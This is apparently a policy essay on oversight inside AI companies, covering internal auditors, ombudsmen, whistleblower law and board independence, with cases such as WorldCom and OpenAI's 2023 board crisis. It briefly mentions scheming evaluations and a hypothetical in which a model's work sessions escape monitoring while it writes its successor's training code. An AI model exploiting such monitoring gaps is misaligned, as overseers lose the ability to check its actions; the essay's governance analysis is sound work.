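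Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings stay current longer, but they can miss technical failures. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

A company can hire its own auditors, contract the work out or mix the two. Employees know the systems and keep sensitive data inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Contractors look more independent but know less about the company. Gomez and colleagues think a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists is the most flexible option. A company can also change its approach as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, contracted out all its internal audit work in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house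 by 2024.

Yearly audits are normal in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues note that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. An auditor's findings could therefore be three models out of date by the next audit. The researchers suggest more frequent audits for the riskiest areas, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after unexpected events, and automated checks that run continuously. Automated checks suit access records and monitoring logs best, since auditors would not have to keep asking engineers for them.

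Auditors can prove more when they have access to more evidence. Organization charts and written procedures show only what a company intends to do. To find out whether a safeguard works, auditors also need interviews, incident records and often technical data. Full access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would increase the risk of theft, but companies can limit that risk. OpenAI once gave Apollo Research restricted, temporary access to two models' internal reasoning so it could look for signs of scheming.

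Gomez and colleagues compare these options but do not test them, so nobody yet knows how well any would work in an AI company.

### A complaint channel outside management

An auditor has to decide where to look, and employees often know about a problem first. An ombudsman would let them report it without management learning who they are. The ombudsman would have to keep their identities from the chief executive too. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to get the bank's security staff to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing one of his hires. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job.

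Confidentiality alone may not be enough to persuade AI employees to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in company equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were legal.

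Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. An outsider can't tell who is right, which is a good reason to have an ombudsman examine such a dismissal before it takes effect. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that further firings at OpenAI have exposed the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers professionally, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

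California's AI law already requires part of what an ombudsman would do. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send each complainant monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. If a complaint accuses a director or officer, that person is not entitled to see it. But the company still runs the channel, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection. The law's special protections cover employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered such a risk might have to rely on older laws.

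A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report specific dangers that a company has failed to address, or who report crimes. Senator Charles Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes. An ombudsman would still be useful if the bill passed, because an employee may want a safeguard fixed without starting a legal case. But if only six people work on a secret model, the details of a complaint may identify who made it, whatever the rules are.

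### Analysts who work for the directors

Stix and colleagues propose two bodies to govern internal deployment. A team of employees would test each advanced model before the company used it and apply any technical restrictions. A more independent board, made up of outside experts or, eventually, government officials, would then decide whether to allow the use, who could have access and for what purpose.

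This would force a company to make a deliberate decision about internal use. The board could ask outside experts for help, but it would still depend heavily on one report from a team inside the company. A few analysts who worked only for the directors could check that report, and they should state plainly where they disagree with the company's team. Before the Iraq war, Douglas Feith's staff at the Pentagon did not state plainly where they disagreed with the intelligence agencies.

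The analysts would have to work quickly. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it gave staff wide access to its Mythos Preview model. The analysts would need to follow such tests as they ran, because they would have no time to question results they first saw at the end of that day.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a person's pay or promotion should not depend on whether a decision they are meant to challenge goes ahead. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which may rise in value after a successful launch. They should therefore pay the directors' analysts and the auditors entirely in cash.

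### A chief executive closes an inquiry

Suppose a company is using an unreleased model to write training code for its successor. An engineer finds that the monitoring system has skipped one in 25 of the model's work sessions for two months. The head of security opens an inquiry into what the model did in those sessions. The chief executive orders him to close it, because the fault is fixed and the inquiry would delay the next training run.

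If nobody works independently for the board, the inquiry probably ends there. The directors may later read, accurately, that the company found and repaired a gap in its monitoring, but they would not learn from this that nobody had examined the missing sessions.

If an AI company had an internal auditor, the chief executive could close the security team's inquiry but not the auditor's. The auditor's charter would need to include this limit explicitly. In the Kid Rock helicopter case, the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate because Pete Hegseth had already closed the matter. At the AI company, the auditor would preserve the logs, tell the safety committee and, if the risk looked serious, pause the training run. If the chief executive objected on security grounds, the committee would decide.

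An ombudsman might not hear that the inquiry had been closed unless somebody complained. If the engineer complained, the ombudsman could ask why it had ended, report an unsatisfactory answer to the independent directors and protect the engineer from reprisal. This could take weeks, by which time the training run might have finished.

The directors' analysts would notice the problem if the board had to approve the run and the papers mentioned the inquiry. They would ask for its results, learn that there were none, and advise the committee to postpone its vote. If management left the inquiry out of the papers, the analysts could easily miss it. The auditor is therefore the best protection in this case, but might never have found the gap without the engineer.

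The directors could still side with the chief executive under any of these designs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the company at least record who overrode a warning and why. They accept that such a record achieves little unless it can lead to consequences.

Something similar happened at the telecommunications company WorldCom in June 2002. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone an audit that was about to expose false accounts. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead. About two weeks later the company fired Sullivan and admitted to misstating $3.8 billion. Because Cooper had access to the board, Sullivan could not stall her, but the fraud had already gone on for more than a year.

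### Can directors resist management and investors?

A board that wants to slow a profitable AI project may get much less support than WorldCom's directors did, because they were acting against an accounting fraud. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Stix and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that an independent board may achieve little if others can overrule or disband it.

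The directors had given employees and investors almost no evidence for their decision. An auditor's findings might have helped them explain it, or shown them that their case was weak. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. But better information would not have removed the staff's financial interest in keeping the company together. Wiblin argues that companies behave better because they fear losing employees who come to see them as the bad guys, but at OpenAI in 2023 the same fear worked against the board.

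Anthropic's trust partly solves the problem of investors, because they cannot vote out the directors it elects. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Each founder holds more than 240 million shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the people who can overrule the trust would also have a great deal of money at stake.

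A board under pressure could also dismiss its own auditor or ombudsman. Congress tried to protect inspectors general by requiring notice and reasons for a dismissal, but President Trump ignored the requirement in January 2025. A company can write stronger protections into a contract, such as full pay for the rest of a fixed term. This would make dismissal more expensive, but the largest AI companies could easily afford it.

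Publicity would probably be a better deterrent. A listed American company that changes its outside financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the company's account is correct. AI companies could adopt the same rule when they replace their chief internal auditor or ombudsman, and send the letter to their embedded evaluators and state regulators.

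A board that agrees with management may never create these positions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board. It lets them choose who does the checking. A regulator could ask each company to name that person and explain who can dismiss them.
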